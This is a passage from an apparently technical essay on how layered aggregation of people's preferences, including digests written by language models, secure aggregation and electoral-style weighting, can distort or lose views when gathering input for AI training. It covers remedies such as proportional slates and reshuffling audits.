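The traditional argument for direct majority rule is that any other rule gives some people more say than others. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that a majority of one should be "as sacred as if unanimous", since the only alternative is force. Someone who accepts this argument will consider it an error for Q to beat P, or for an average to give an Australian 50 times the weight of an Indian.

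Weighting groups equally also gives a lot of power to whoever draws the boundaries. If the software split the group of 100 into two like-minded groups of 50, P's product would fall from 0.18 to 0.036, because the same objection would count twice. Under a plain average of countries, a country that split in two would double its weight. The minimum rule doesn't have this flaw, since dividing a like-minded group leaves the lowest rate unchanged, but it lets a very small group decide the outcome.

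The best argument for protecting groups is that some people would otherwise lose every time. Suppose a group of 900 people and a group of 100 disagree on each of 100 decisions. Under direct majority rule, the larger group wins every decision, even though all votes count equally. If opinions are instead divided within each group, people who lose on one question win on others, and the need for protection is much weaker. A developer can tell these situations apart only by tracking the same people's answers across many questions.

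However, multiplying the agreement rates wouldn't give the smaller group a fair share of those 100 decisions. Each proposal would have no support in one of the two groups, so it would score close to zero and fail. When a question left out of the constitution comes up, the model still has to behave in some way, and how it behaves depends on the rest of its training, which the developer controls. A group that liked the existing behavior would therefore benefit from the deadlock.

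People who favor protection also disagree about what kind of opposition should count most. Suppose 30 people in each of two groups support a statement and 40 people oppose it. If the groups have 70 and 30 members, all the opponents are in the larger one and the product is 0.43. If each group has 50 members, the opponents are evenly divided and the product is 0.36. Blair and colleagues point out that one could defend the lower score for divided opposition, because opposition from varied people may be more worrying than opposition from one camp. But they also cite work on veto rights that supports the reverse ordering, because a large bloc of like-minded people shouldn't be left dissatisfied. They find no decisive reason to prefer either view, and propose a score that ignores how the opponents are distributed.

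A different argument applies to countries, because they can be parties to an agreement as well as collections of people. The EU's member states joined as states, and their own authorities have to enforce much of the AI Act. Giving each state one vote reflects its consent and its responsibility for enforcement. The same reasoning could apply to federated training if real national institutions took part, since a small country might refuse to join if its people's answers would hardly affect the result. A compromise would be to use weights that grow more slowly than population, such as the square root of population.

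Consent of this kind justifies equal votes between states better than equal weight for opinion groups. Nobody in a Polis cluster agreed to join it, and most participants never learn which one they are in. A cluster has no representative to bargain for it, and a few more votes might change its membership. The groups in the US survey are also just categories that researchers chose, and the same person belongs to several at once. A developer who gives such groups equal weight needs a separate reason, such as evidence that the same people keep losing on questions that matter to them.

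## What model-written digests keep and lose

A digest gives the next stage text instead of the votes, percentages or scores that countries and opinion groups send. The text includes no margins of support and no fixed list of options, so readers have to guess from the wording how many people held each view.

Large consultations produce more text than organizers can easily read. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) proposes using language models to cluster and summarize thousands of contributions, a job that otherwise takes teams of trained facilitators. Early models had to summarize long texts in layers because they could read so little at once. One system for summarizing books used a model that could read only about 1,500 words at a time, so it summarized sections and then combined the summaries. That limit matters much less now. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*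 (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of text leading models can read grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025.

A better reason for layering today is to help people check the result, because nobody can easily tell whether one page fairly reflects 1,000 opinions. Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. A model would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, then one for all ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, though the proposal is still untested.

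### Summarizing a parliament's debates

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, built and tested a system that also works in three stages.

1. A model summarizes each speech separately, using a template that covers the issue, the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and a few quotations.
2. From these summaries, the model writes four digests of the whole debate: one each for issues, positions, arguments and proposals.
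3. The model combines the four digests into one.

The researchers compared this system with a single-pass digest and with a shorter version that skips the second stage. They ran five models on 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. To score a digest, they had another model reconstruct from it what each speaker had said, then measured how closely the reconstruction matched the original speech.

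In single-pass digests, speakers in the middle of a debate generally scored lowest, although the effect was weak for GPT-5. The two smallest models left out many of them. Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention made no real difference. The three-stage system largely removed the pattern, but partly by lowering the opening speakers' scores. In the fitted curves for Claude Sonnet 4, the score of a speaker halfway through rises from about 0.17 to 0.26, while the first speaker's falls from 0.46 to 0.38. The shorter version was less reliable, and in the two smallest models it increased the advantage of speakers near the end.

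So extra layers can improve coverage, at least when they follow the structure of the material. Earlier work that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that layering helped with scientific papers, which have standard sections, but made results worse for the other kinds of text it tested.

Even with layering, speakers of languages other than English got less faithful coverage, including when the models worked from official English translations. The researchers suspect that some of the loss happens in translation, an earlier layer, because the Parliament translates some speeches through a third language. Layering also exposed a gap between parties. Once the digests by Phi-4, one of the small models, covered mid-debate speakers, they represented left-of-center parties better than others. The Claude models had a similar gap. It arose mainly because the digests left out more of what other parties'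 speakers had said. They didn't misreport those speakers noticeably more often.

### A view held by one person in five

Suppose 500 people comment on a proposed rule in five pools of 100. A model writes a digest of each pool, then a digest of the five digests. At both stages, it keeps any view found in at least 25% of its inputs. One view has 100 supporters, or 20% of the total.

| Where the 100 supporters are | Share of those pools | Pool digests with the view | In the final digest? |
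|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over five pools | 20% | 0 of 5 | No |
| All in one pool | 100% | 1 of 5 (20%) | No |
| 50 in each of two pools | 50% | 2 of 5 (40%) | Yes |

The view disappears at the first layer if its supporters are spread evenly across the pools, and at the second if they fill one pool. A single digest of all 500 comments would also omit it under the same rule, so layering changes the outcome only when the supporters are split between two pools. The view then appears in 40% of the pool digests, twice its share of the comments.

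Placement can matter more than numbers. Fifty supporters are enough to get a view into the final digest if 25 of them are in each of two pools. Yet 196 supporters can disappear if they fill one pool and have 24 members in each of the others. These 50 people resemble the small winning coalitions that layered majorities allow. With many large pools and L layers, a view can survive with about

(1/4)^L

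of the population behind it, and can vanish with anything up to

1 − (3/4)^L.

For two layers, these limits are about 6% and 44%. For three they are 1.6% and 58%, so even a majority's view can disappear.

If the developer assigns people to pools at random, the 100 supporters reach the cutoff in two or more pools only about 4% of the time. Random assignment therefore nearly always leaves the view out, as a single digest would.

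Repetition affects what language models keep, though they don't apply a fixed quota. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested whether side instructions survive when a model condenses a long conversation. An instruction's chance of surviving rose steeply up to about ten repetitions and increased little after about 30. If opinions behave the same way, the number of people who mention a view may matter more than their percentage, and 20 supporters in a pool of 100 might often be enough for it to survive.

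A summary can omit a request even when it comes from a large share of a very small group. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) gives an example with three customers, two asking about booking train tickets and one wanting a refund. The summary is "Questions about booking train tickets." A later stage that receives only this summary cannot recover the refund request.

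In all these cases, a view either disappears or ends up with the wrong share. Voting theorems can model both problems, but summarizing text can also change its meaning. Suppose 100 people would let a chatbot discuss medication doses only if it adds a warning, and a digest reports that 100 people would let it discuss doses. The count is right, but the digest attributes to them an opinion they don't hold. The theorems don't model this error, because they assume that a vote for A is still a vote for A when it reaches the next layer.

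### How well digests cover minority opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* measures coverage using a dataset called DeliberationBank. For each of ten questions, on topics such as tipping, tariffs and refugees, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion. Five models summarized samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions and rated how well a summary for that question represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

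The researchers trained a small model on these judgments and used it to score digests by 18 language models from 0 to 1. Average scores rose as the input grew from ten opinions to about 100, then leveled off. They interpret the leveling off as a sign that models make poor use of larger inputs. But scores didn't fall when a model read 300 opinions at once, so this isn't a reason to split them into three batches.

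To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new responses to each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed respondents' lives. They asked respondents whether their view differed from most Americans'. Those who said yes received lower representation scores than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content. These scored lower by an average of 0.03 and 0.04 on the two questions, compared with a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002 for randomly chosen subsets. Across the ten original questions, unusual opinions scored about 0.036 lower on average.

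Chance can't explain differences of that size, but other things might. A digest that gave each view space in proportion to its support would also reflect a rare view less fully than a common one. The automatic judge could also produce the same gap if it gives unusual opinions low scores whatever the digest contains. Its scores have a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's judgments, although the correlation for the best general-purpose model was only about 0.20.

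It is also unclear who counts as a minority. The people who described themselves as one and the people with unusual opinions overlapped by less than 10%. One self-described minority member was unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, which is not a rare position. The gaps are therefore reasonable evidence of weaker coverage, but they don't measure how many views were lost.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the order of opinions matters. Its introduction lists order bias among the findings, but its analysis of two models found no consistent effect of an opinion's place in the list. The lack of a consistent effect also differs from the result for parliamentary debates, perhaps because the two studies define coverage differently. In DeliberationBank, a digest can cover a person's opinion by including the same point from anyone, while Cunningham and colleagues required it to attribute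 the point to the right speaker.

### What each further layer removes

DeliberationBank tests only single digests. Most experiments on repeated summarizing come from research on coding assistants, which condense long conversations when their context window fills up. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) used a model to generate ten long conversations about software projects and write 1,146 questions about their content. In each of three cycles, they condensed the text to about a sixth of its length and then added a long new conversation about the same project.

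| Text available when answering | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full original conversation | 90.1% |
| After one cycle | 43.2% |
| After three cycles | 36.8% |
| None | 11.8% |

The model could answer 11.8% of the questions with no text and 90.1% with the original conversations, a gain of 78.3 percentage points. The first cycle removed 60% of that gain, and the next two together removed about a fifth of what was left. After all three cycles, about half of the gain remained on questions about users' working preferences, the closest thing in the experiment to opinions, compared with 29% on questions about project facts. However, some of the loss may come from the new material added in each cycle rather than from the condensing.

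*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) found a similar loss when a system read a long document in chunks and kept replacing its notes with a new summary. At the end, it recalled 33% to 56% of twelve facts and did worst when it summarized most often. Recall stayed near 95% when the system could look up the original text.

Averages can hide losses that happen all at once. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent saw ten facts in a file, which the researchers then deleted. Across two versions of the experiment, each of the 246 summaries the agent's software wrote contained either all ten facts or none. When the agent came across the facts again by accident, they lasted for about one more round of summarizing. *ReadingMachine* (2026) describes a layered system that restores points missing from its theme summaries, but an optional later step that removes repetition can delete them again.

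*ConCise* (2026) uses a standard result from information theory to explain why a later summary can't undo an earlier loss. Let Z be a fact in the original text, S₁ the first digest, and S₂ a digest written only from S₁. Then

I(Z; S₂) ≤ I(Z; S₁),

where I measures how much a digest reveals about the fact. The second digest may lose nothing, but it can't recover what the first one left out. The inequality compares a digest with its own input, not with a single-pass digest of everything. It therefore doesn't contradict the parliamentary results, where reading a whole debate at once lost more of the middle speakers than summarizing it in three stages.

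How much a loss matters depends on what people use the text for. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased medical notes five times in succession. The notes remained just as useful for predicting whether a patient would return to the hospital, but became steadily less useful for assigning diagnostic codes, which depends on fine detail. A developer who checks only whether a digest gets the overall level of support right could similarly miss that it has dropped conditions and exceptions.

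These experiments show that repeated summarizing can lose a lot, especially in the first round. But none of them followed many people's opinions through successive digests, so their percentages aren't estimates of how many views a public consultation would lose.

### Changes of meaning

The clearest evidence that meaning can drift comes from translation. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news item was about a lorry driver who was fined after the rock he was carrying fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. With Thai as the other language, the driver's fine had become a $50,000 fine for a bus by the tenth round, and $50,000 in compensation paid to a bus by the fiftieth. The vehicle, the falling rock and the figure 50,000 all survived, so a check for missing topics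 would find little wrong.

For news articles, one of the two main models lost factual accuracy more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. Stricter prompts and less random output reduced the drift. The models were small and are now old, and a digest would normally pass through two or three layers, not 50, so the experiment is better evidence of what kind of error to look for than of how common it is likely to be.

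Merging summaries can also add content. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeated merging can amplify statements a model has invented. In their tests on legal and narrative texts, giving the model relevant passages from the source produced better summaries. In a consultation, an invented statement could lead the final digest to report a view that no participant expressed.

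### Group statements that participants vote on

One safeguard is to ask the participants whether they accept the text. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested such a system, the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Members of a small group, usually five people, privately write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule uses the predictions to choose which statements to show. The members rank these, write criticisms of the winner, and then rank a set of revised statements.

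In 75 groups, participants preferred the system's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants who had some training and earned a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Outside readers found the system's statements clearer and more informative. In further experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time, and groups ended up less divided than they began.

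The results for minorities are mixed. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave the minority more than its share. But outside readers saw no difference between the system and the human mediators in whether their statements included the minority view, and they thought the system captured the majority's view better. Support for the majority position also grew during the process, so a researcher would need people's opinions from before the deliberation to tell whether a statement contradicts what they originally thought.

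*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) objects that fair treatment on average gives the minority in a particular group no guarantee. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that lets even a slight majority override everyone else. Suppose it has 99 neutral drafts, which voters consider interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting draft, it wins. Chooi and colleagues propose a guarantee that would let groups block such statements. For example, if 30% of participants all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to a particular one, the voting rule can't choose it. In simulations with opinions generated by ChatGPT, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well short of this standard.

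Agreement may also be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself didn't think people should structure deliberation to reach consensus. Tessler, Evans and colleagues raise a related practical concern that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements. Everybody could accept such a statement, but a developer might learn little from it about what people want.

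Their plan for 1,000 residents keeps the groups small but adds layers that the original experiments didn't have. If every stage followed the majority of its inputs, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, 216 in total, could decide the outcome. Above the first level, the system would also have to predict how whole tables would rank the drafts, although its designers trained it to predict how individuals would rank them.

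## Designs that reduce the distortion and what they cost

The simplest way to prevent an inversion is for each block to report its vote count instead of its winner, since counts add up to the same total however people are grouped. This eliminates inversions when one question has two possible answers. It takes almost no extra work if the developer already holds the individual labels, but it is harder if the counts are meant to stay private.

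### Adding private counts

*Secure aggregation* lets a server learn the sum of several participants' numbers without seeing the individual numbers. In the best-known method, each pair of participants agrees on a random number, called a mask. *OLYMPIA* (2023) explains that one participant adds the mask to its own number and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the sum.

Suppose the three pools use masks of 37, 58 and 81. They add or subtract 100 until each number is between 0 and 99, so −142 becomes 58.

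| Pool | Margin for A | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators 1–3 | +1 | +37 +58 | 96 |
| Annotators 4–6 | +1 | −37 +81 | 45 |
| Annotators 7–9 | −3 | −58 −81 | 58 |
| Total | −1 | 0 | 99, meaning −1 |

If a pool loses its connection partway through, its masks no longer cancel. The original protocol, which *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) credits to researchers at Google, handles this by having participants hold pieces of one another's secrets. The protocol takes five rounds of communication. A dishonest server could remove a participant's masks by falsely claiming that the participant had dropped out. In the defense that *FederBoost* (2020) describes, each participant adds a second mask, and the others never help the server remove both.

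These precautions take a lot of resources when there are many participants. According to *DisAgg* (2026), a later version cuts the server's workload from roughly N² to N log N for N participants by having each one share masks with only a few others. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wan and Caire, 2026) studies how much communication and randomness any such protocol needs. The precautions would be easier to use with national institutions or annotation companies than with millions of phones. *FederBoost* assumes that its participants are large organizations that stay connected, which makes the protocol much simpler.

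Privacy also makes bad reports harder to catch, as *SAFELearning* (2021) warns. A pool of three could report a margin of −300. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Cook, Patton and Schoppmann, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes protocols in which several servers check that each report is valid, and no server sees an individual report as long as at least one of them follows the protocol. Such a check could reject −300, but not a false report of −3. Masks also protect little when there are few pools. Any two of the three pools could together work out the third's margin by subtracting their own margins from the total.

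The server must also calculate its result from a sum. This works for an average and for alpha aggregation with a fixed α, but not for the minimum. In the adaptive method that Srewa and colleagues tested, the server receives each group's reward separately, so masking would require a redesign. Other systems don't pass up votes. In FedBiscuit, described in *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026), each participant trains a small model to pick the better of two answers, and the server merges these models. Merging models is not the same as adding votes, so it may not give the direct result.

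Even exact totals don't solve every problem. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) criticizes existing federated methods for fitting one reward model to people whose preferences conflict. Pooling everyone's labels has the same drawback.

### Weighting the blocks

If blocks can report only a winner, as when each country casts one vote on a council, a designer can give larger blocks more weight. In 1946, the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed weights proportional to the square root of population, to give every individual the same chance of deciding the outcome.

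Suppose a block has n voters, where n is odd, and each votes by flipping a coin. One voter decides the block's result only if the other n − 1 split evenly, which has probability

C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2^(n − 1) ≈ √(2 / (πn)),

where C counts the ways to choose half of the other voters. This is about 8% in a block of 101 people and 0.8% in a block of 10,001. A block 100 times larger therefore gives each member a tenth of the influence over its result. With many blocks and no dominant one, a block's chance of deciding the council's vote is roughly proportional to its weight w. A voter's overall chance is then proportional to w/√n, which is equal for everybody if w is proportional to √n.

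Kirsch and Toth instead look for the weights that bring the council's weighted vote as close as possible, on average, to the popular margin. If opinions in different blocks are independent, the best weight for a block is proportional to the average size of its margin. For a block of n coin-flipping voters, that average is about √(2n/π), so this goal also leads to Penrose's rule.

However, people in the same country share news, traditions and institutions, and even a slight shared leaning changes which weights are best. In a block of a million coin-flipping voters, the average margin is about 800 votes, while a shared leaning of 50.5% to 49.5% produces a margin of about 10,000. In a block of 100 people, the same leaning adds only one vote, compared with a typical chance margin of eight. The margin from a shared leaning grows in proportion to population, so for large blocks the best weights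 become proportional to population too.

If opinions are also correlated across blocks, the best weights have a part proportional to population plus the same constant for every block. The constant arises because each block's vote is also evidence about the opinion they all share, and a small country's vote is about as informative on this as a large one's. In Kirsch and Toth's first example, where local and global influences are equally strong, solving for 27 blocks gives each a weight proportional to its population share plus 1/29. The table applies the different rules to Germany and Malta.

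| Rule | Germany's weight as a multiple of Malta's |
|---|---|
| Equal votes | 1 |
| Proportional plus the constant | about 6 |
| Square root | about 12 |
| Proportional | about 150 |

Kirsch and Toth note that the square-root rule usually helps small groups more than the constant does, but the constant helps more for a country as small as Malta.

Using any of these formulas requires an assumption about how opinions are related, and people may dispute it. If the correlation between blocks is extremely strong, almost any weights work equally well, and in some versions of the model the best weights are even negative. Weights also can't restore the margins that blocks left out, so A still wins in the annotators' equal-sized pools.

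If countries report percentages, weighting them by population already estimates the result of a direct count. Square-root weights would move the estimate away from that result, so a designer would need another reason to use them, such as persuading small countries to take part.

### Sending proportional delegations

A block can also send several delegates, divided in proportion to its members' votes. Suppose there are many equal blocks, each with ten delegates and ordinary rounding. A side with 45% support in a block gets five delegates, so the smallest share of the vote that can win overall is just over 45%, compared with just over 25% when each block sends one delegate. More delegates would reduce the rounding error further, but differences in turnout could still reverse a result, as in the simulated Electoral College reforms.

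A trained system can divide its answers in a similar way. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that when two answers are almost tied, both RLHF and Nash learning produce a system that always gives the slightly more popular one, unless a penalty keeps it near its starting model. A tiny change in support can therefore switch the system's answer. They propose that the system's chance of giving an answer should be at least some fraction of the share of people who rank it first. With exact proportionality, a system trained on the nine annotators would give A four times in nine and B five times in nine.

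With three or more answers, pairwise comparisons don't always reveal those shares. Suppose half the annotators rank A > B > C and half rank C > B > A. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if half ranked B > A > C and half ranked C > A > B. Yet A is the favorite of half the annotators in the first case and of nobody in the second. Kim and colleagues' algorithm finds all the population shares that fit the comparisons and bases its choice of answers on them. They tested it on recommendation tasks and on language models.

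The method also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. But by design it sometimes gives less popular answers, which is acceptable when choosing between poems and much less so when choosing a safety rule. An adjustable version gives up some proportionality to favor an answer that wins a majority against each alternative.

### Adding compensatory seats

Several parliaments use a second layer to correct the first. Regions elect members, and then parties with too few seats for their national vote receive extra ones, called compensatory or leveling seats. In 2026, Holdum and Klausen, in *Impossibility Theorem for Two-Tier Electoral Systems*, proved that if at least two regions elect members, no such system can always meet three conditions:

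- Parties keep every seat they win regionally.
- National seat totals match a proportional division of the votes.
- The size of the parliament is fixed.

No fixed number of leveling seats is always enough to make the result proportional. In an example with 100 single-member districts, one party gets 202 votes in each of 99 districts and none in the last, where a second party gets its only 202 votes. Eight other parties get 200 votes in every district. The first party wins 99 seats with 19,998 votes, while the other eight get 20,000 votes each and win nothing. A proportional division must give each of these eight at least as many seats as the first party, which requires at least 8 × 99 = 792 leveling seats. More parties like these eight would require even more.

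The example is extreme, but Denmark had a milder version of the problem in 2022. Its 40 leveling seats could not fully correct the regional results, and the Social Democrats won one more seat than their votes justified, according to the University of Cambridge. That seat gave the left a majority, although the right had won more votes. Germany instead let its parliament grow, from the standard 598 seats to 736 in 2021. A 2023 reform stopped the growth, but district winners are no longer guaranteed a seat.

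Holdum and Klausen propose an algorithm that also doesn't guarantee seats to local winners. It first divides all the seats among parties according to the national vote. It then ranks the parties' claims to seats in each region by the strength of their local support and works down the list, skipping any party that has reached its national total.

The nine annotators can illustrate this if each pool has one seat. Dividing the three seats proportionally gives A one and B two. B takes the unanimous pool first, because its claim is strongest there. A then takes one of the two pools where it leads, but the other goes to B because A already has its one seat. B wins overall, and one pool must report an answer that two of its three members reject. For Brabant in the 1981 Belgian senate election, the algorithm gives the same seats as earlier methods that fix both regional and party totals.

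A developer would face the same conflict if each region chose some of a constitution's principles and the developer then added others to balance the whole document. The developer could let the document grow, accept some imbalance or remove regional choices. Annotator pools don't need this design, because nobody has a stake in a pool's verdict and adding all the votes together is simpler.

### Seat rules that resist gerrymandering

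Aybas, Celebi and Dutt (2026), in *Representation in District-Based Elections*, show what lies between winner-take-all districts and full proportionality. Their two-party model scores each division of seats by

(1 − w) × local mismatch + w × statewide mismatch.

Local mismatch is the number of voters whose district goes to the party they oppose, divided by the population of one district. Statewide mismatch is the gap between a party's seats and its proportional share. The designer chooses w, which ranges from 0 (winner-take-all) to 1 (proportionality).

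| Result in the three pools | Local mismatch | Statewide mismatch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins two | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A wins one | 1 | 1/3 | 1 − 2w/3 |

The totals are equal when w is one half. Above that, the best rule takes one pool away from A and B wins.

Aybas and colleagues call a rule gerrymandering-proof if moving voters between districts never changes either party's number of seats. Only the proportional rule in this family qualifies, but winner-take-all is the only one that guarantees a party never loses a district when its support doesn't fall in any district. The rules in between guarantee neither, but they limit gerrymandering. For a party that already has more than its proportional share, raising w shrinks the set of maps that could give it any particular larger number of seats.

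In North Carolina in 2016, Republicans won 10 of 13 House seats with 53.3% of the vote. By one of the paper's bounds, a weight above about 0.28 would have prevented them from winning ten seats on any map, assuming equal turnout across districts. The drawback is that some districts would have had a representative from the party that lost there.

### Assigning people at random

Random assignment changes who shares a block but not the voting rule. It prevents anyone from arranging the groups to suit one answer and breaks up clusters of opinion. Reversals can still happen by chance. With the nine annotators, a random grouping still makes A the winner 21% of the time.

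With 891 annotators, split four to five as before and randomly divided into 27 pools of 33, the chance that A wins falls below 1%. But the developer could add up all 891 votes instead, so random pools mainly make sense when something else requires pools, such as a limit on how much text a model can read.

Fixed pools have advantages that shuffling would remove. Members of a pool may share a language or specialist training. Mixing survey respondents from different countries would defeat the purpose of a national panel.

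### Replacing one digest with a slate

A digest doesn't have to combine everyone's views into one text. *Generative social choice* produces a slate of several statements that together represent the participants. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model both to write statements and to predict how each participant would rate them. For 100 participants and five statements, the process works as follows:

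1. Find the statement whose 20th-highest predicted rating is as high as possible.
2. Add it to the slate and match it to the 20 people who like it most.
3. Set those 20 aside and repeat with everyone else.

With perfect statements and predictions from the model, if all 20 members of a group would give the same statement at least a certain rating, at least one of them gets a statement from the slate that they rate at least that highly. This is because all 20 are still available when the process chooses the statement that leads it to set aside the first of them. It could choose their common statement, so whatever it chooses must have at least 20 ratings that high, including that first member's.

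In the earlier example of 500 comments, a slate of five statements would have to include a distinctive view with 100 supporters, wherever those supporters were. The guarantee mostly holds with layering too. Suppose each pool of 100 sends five statements to the next stage. If the view has 20 supporters in every pool, they secure one statement from each. If all 100 supporters are in one pool, they secure all five of its statements. Either way, the view has five of the 25 statements at the next stage, which guarantees it a place on a final slate of five. If the supporters are split evenly between two pools, rounding can leave the view with four statements, one short of guaranteeing a place. The slate thus works like a proportional delegation made up of statements, with the same small rounding errors.

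Reading people in batches can still weaken the guarantee when opinions are more complicated. Fish and colleagues prove that with 500 participants and five statements, no method can guarantee representation if the writing model never reads more than 80 people at once. A batch may have many statements that appeal only to its members, and these can hide one that is popular across the whole population. If opinions have a simpler structure, random samples are enough. The sample size needed doesn't depend on the number of participants, but it grows with the fourth power of the number of statements, so sampling reduces the reading mainly in very large consultations.

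Real models only approximate the perfect ones in the proof. In a survey on abortion policy, GPT-4o's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. In a separate pilot, Fish and colleagues turned 100 Americans' opinions on chatbot personalization into a slate of five statements. They asked 100 other people how well a statement on the slate captured their view. Seventy-five said perfectly and 18 said mostly. This shows that the slate covered most opinions, but not that it gave each opinion space in proportion to its support.

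*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up paper, addresses both model errors and how space is divided among groups. Its method sets a total word limit and gives larger groups more words. Its guarantee of representation weakens gradually as the model gets worse. For example, if the model finds statements with only half as many supporters as the best available, a group may need to be twice as large to be sure of representation.

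They compared their system, PROSE, with several other methods. One sorted people into clusters and wrote a statement for each, much like an ordinary layered digest. Another gave a model all the texts in a single prompt. The table shows how many of the alternative statements they sampled would have exposed a failure of representation, so lower numbers are better.

| Source of opinions | PROSE | Clusters | Single prompt |
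|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control reviews, all ratings | 19% | 30% | 65% |
| Birth control reviews, selected ratings | 14% | 23% | 36% |
| Obesity drug reviews | 10% | 17% | 39% |
| Suggestions for Bowling Green, Kentucky | 5% | 37% | 13% |

PROSE did best on all four datasets, but each had only 41 or 80 people. GPT-4o also supplied the ratings behind these figures, although with a different procedure from the one inside PROSE. The people who wrote the reviews and suggestions didn't judge the slates.

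A slate takes many more model calls than one summary, and it leaves the final decision to someone else. If it includes both a statement that a chatbot should remember its users and a statement that it should forget them, the developer still has to choose.

### Auditing the layers

A developer can also keep the existing layers and audit them by counting raw preferences directly and by repeatedly reshuffling people among the blocks to see how often the winner changes.

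The nine annotators are few enough to check every grouping. A wins only if two pools each contain two of its supporters. There are three ways to split those four people into pairs and 5 × 4 = 20 ways to add a B supporter to each pair, which accounts for A's 60 wins in the 280 groupings. An audit would report the result like this:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Actual pools | A wins, 2–1 |
| Direct count | B wins, 5–4 |
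| All groupings | A wins 21%, B wins 79% |

The last row shows that A won because of an uncommon arrangement. The winner can also change often under reshuffling when opinion is nearly even, so frequent changes don't prove that the result is wrong. Identifying an inversion requires the direct count. With larger groups, 1,000 random reshuffles are enough to estimate the percentages to within about three points.

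Counting only a sample saves money but may not settle a close result. A majority in a random sample of three of the nine annotators favors B only 60% of the time. In a large population with the same five-to-four split, a sample of about 300 people would usually identify the majority, but a 51–49 split would need nearly 10,000. Estimating an overall error rate is much cheaper. If layering reversed 5% of a dataset's labels, directly recounting 1,000 randomly chosen comparisons would estimate that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

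Digests need an extra control, because a model can write different summaries of the same comments. The developer should rerun the model on unchanged batches and check whether reshuffling changes the final summary more than rerunning does. With five batches and one final summary, 100 reshuffles take 600 model calls, plus the control runs. For countries, the audit measures how much national boundaries affect the result, but it can't establish whether they should affect it.

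Auditing also conflicts with privacy. Secure aggregation gives the server the direct total but hides individual votes, so the server can't regroup participants. To do that, the developer would need some participants' permission to keep their individual answers.

### Matching designs to layers

The last column covers tests on AI systems or on opinions about them, most of which measured something other than inversions.

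| Design | Annotator pools | Regional panels | Digests | Tested on AI pipelines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts or margins | Best default | Useful, with population weights | Only for views a model can count | Partly, in federated training |
| Block weights | No help if pools are equal | Useful if countries report only winners | Little use | Adaptive weights only |
| Proportional delegations | Possible, but counts are simpler | Keep national minorities visible | Use a slate | Yes, as proportional answers |
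| Compensatory seats | Unnecessary | Possible, but local choices may lose | No direct equivalent | No known test |
| Random assignment | Cheap, but some reversals remain | Unsuitable | Easy, but may drop scattered views | No known test as a remedy |
| Slate of statements | Unnecessary for fixed answers | Can carry minority views upward | Best fit | Yes, in a small pilot |
| Reshuffling audit | Cheap if labels are kept | Needs individual answers | Needs many model calls | No known test |
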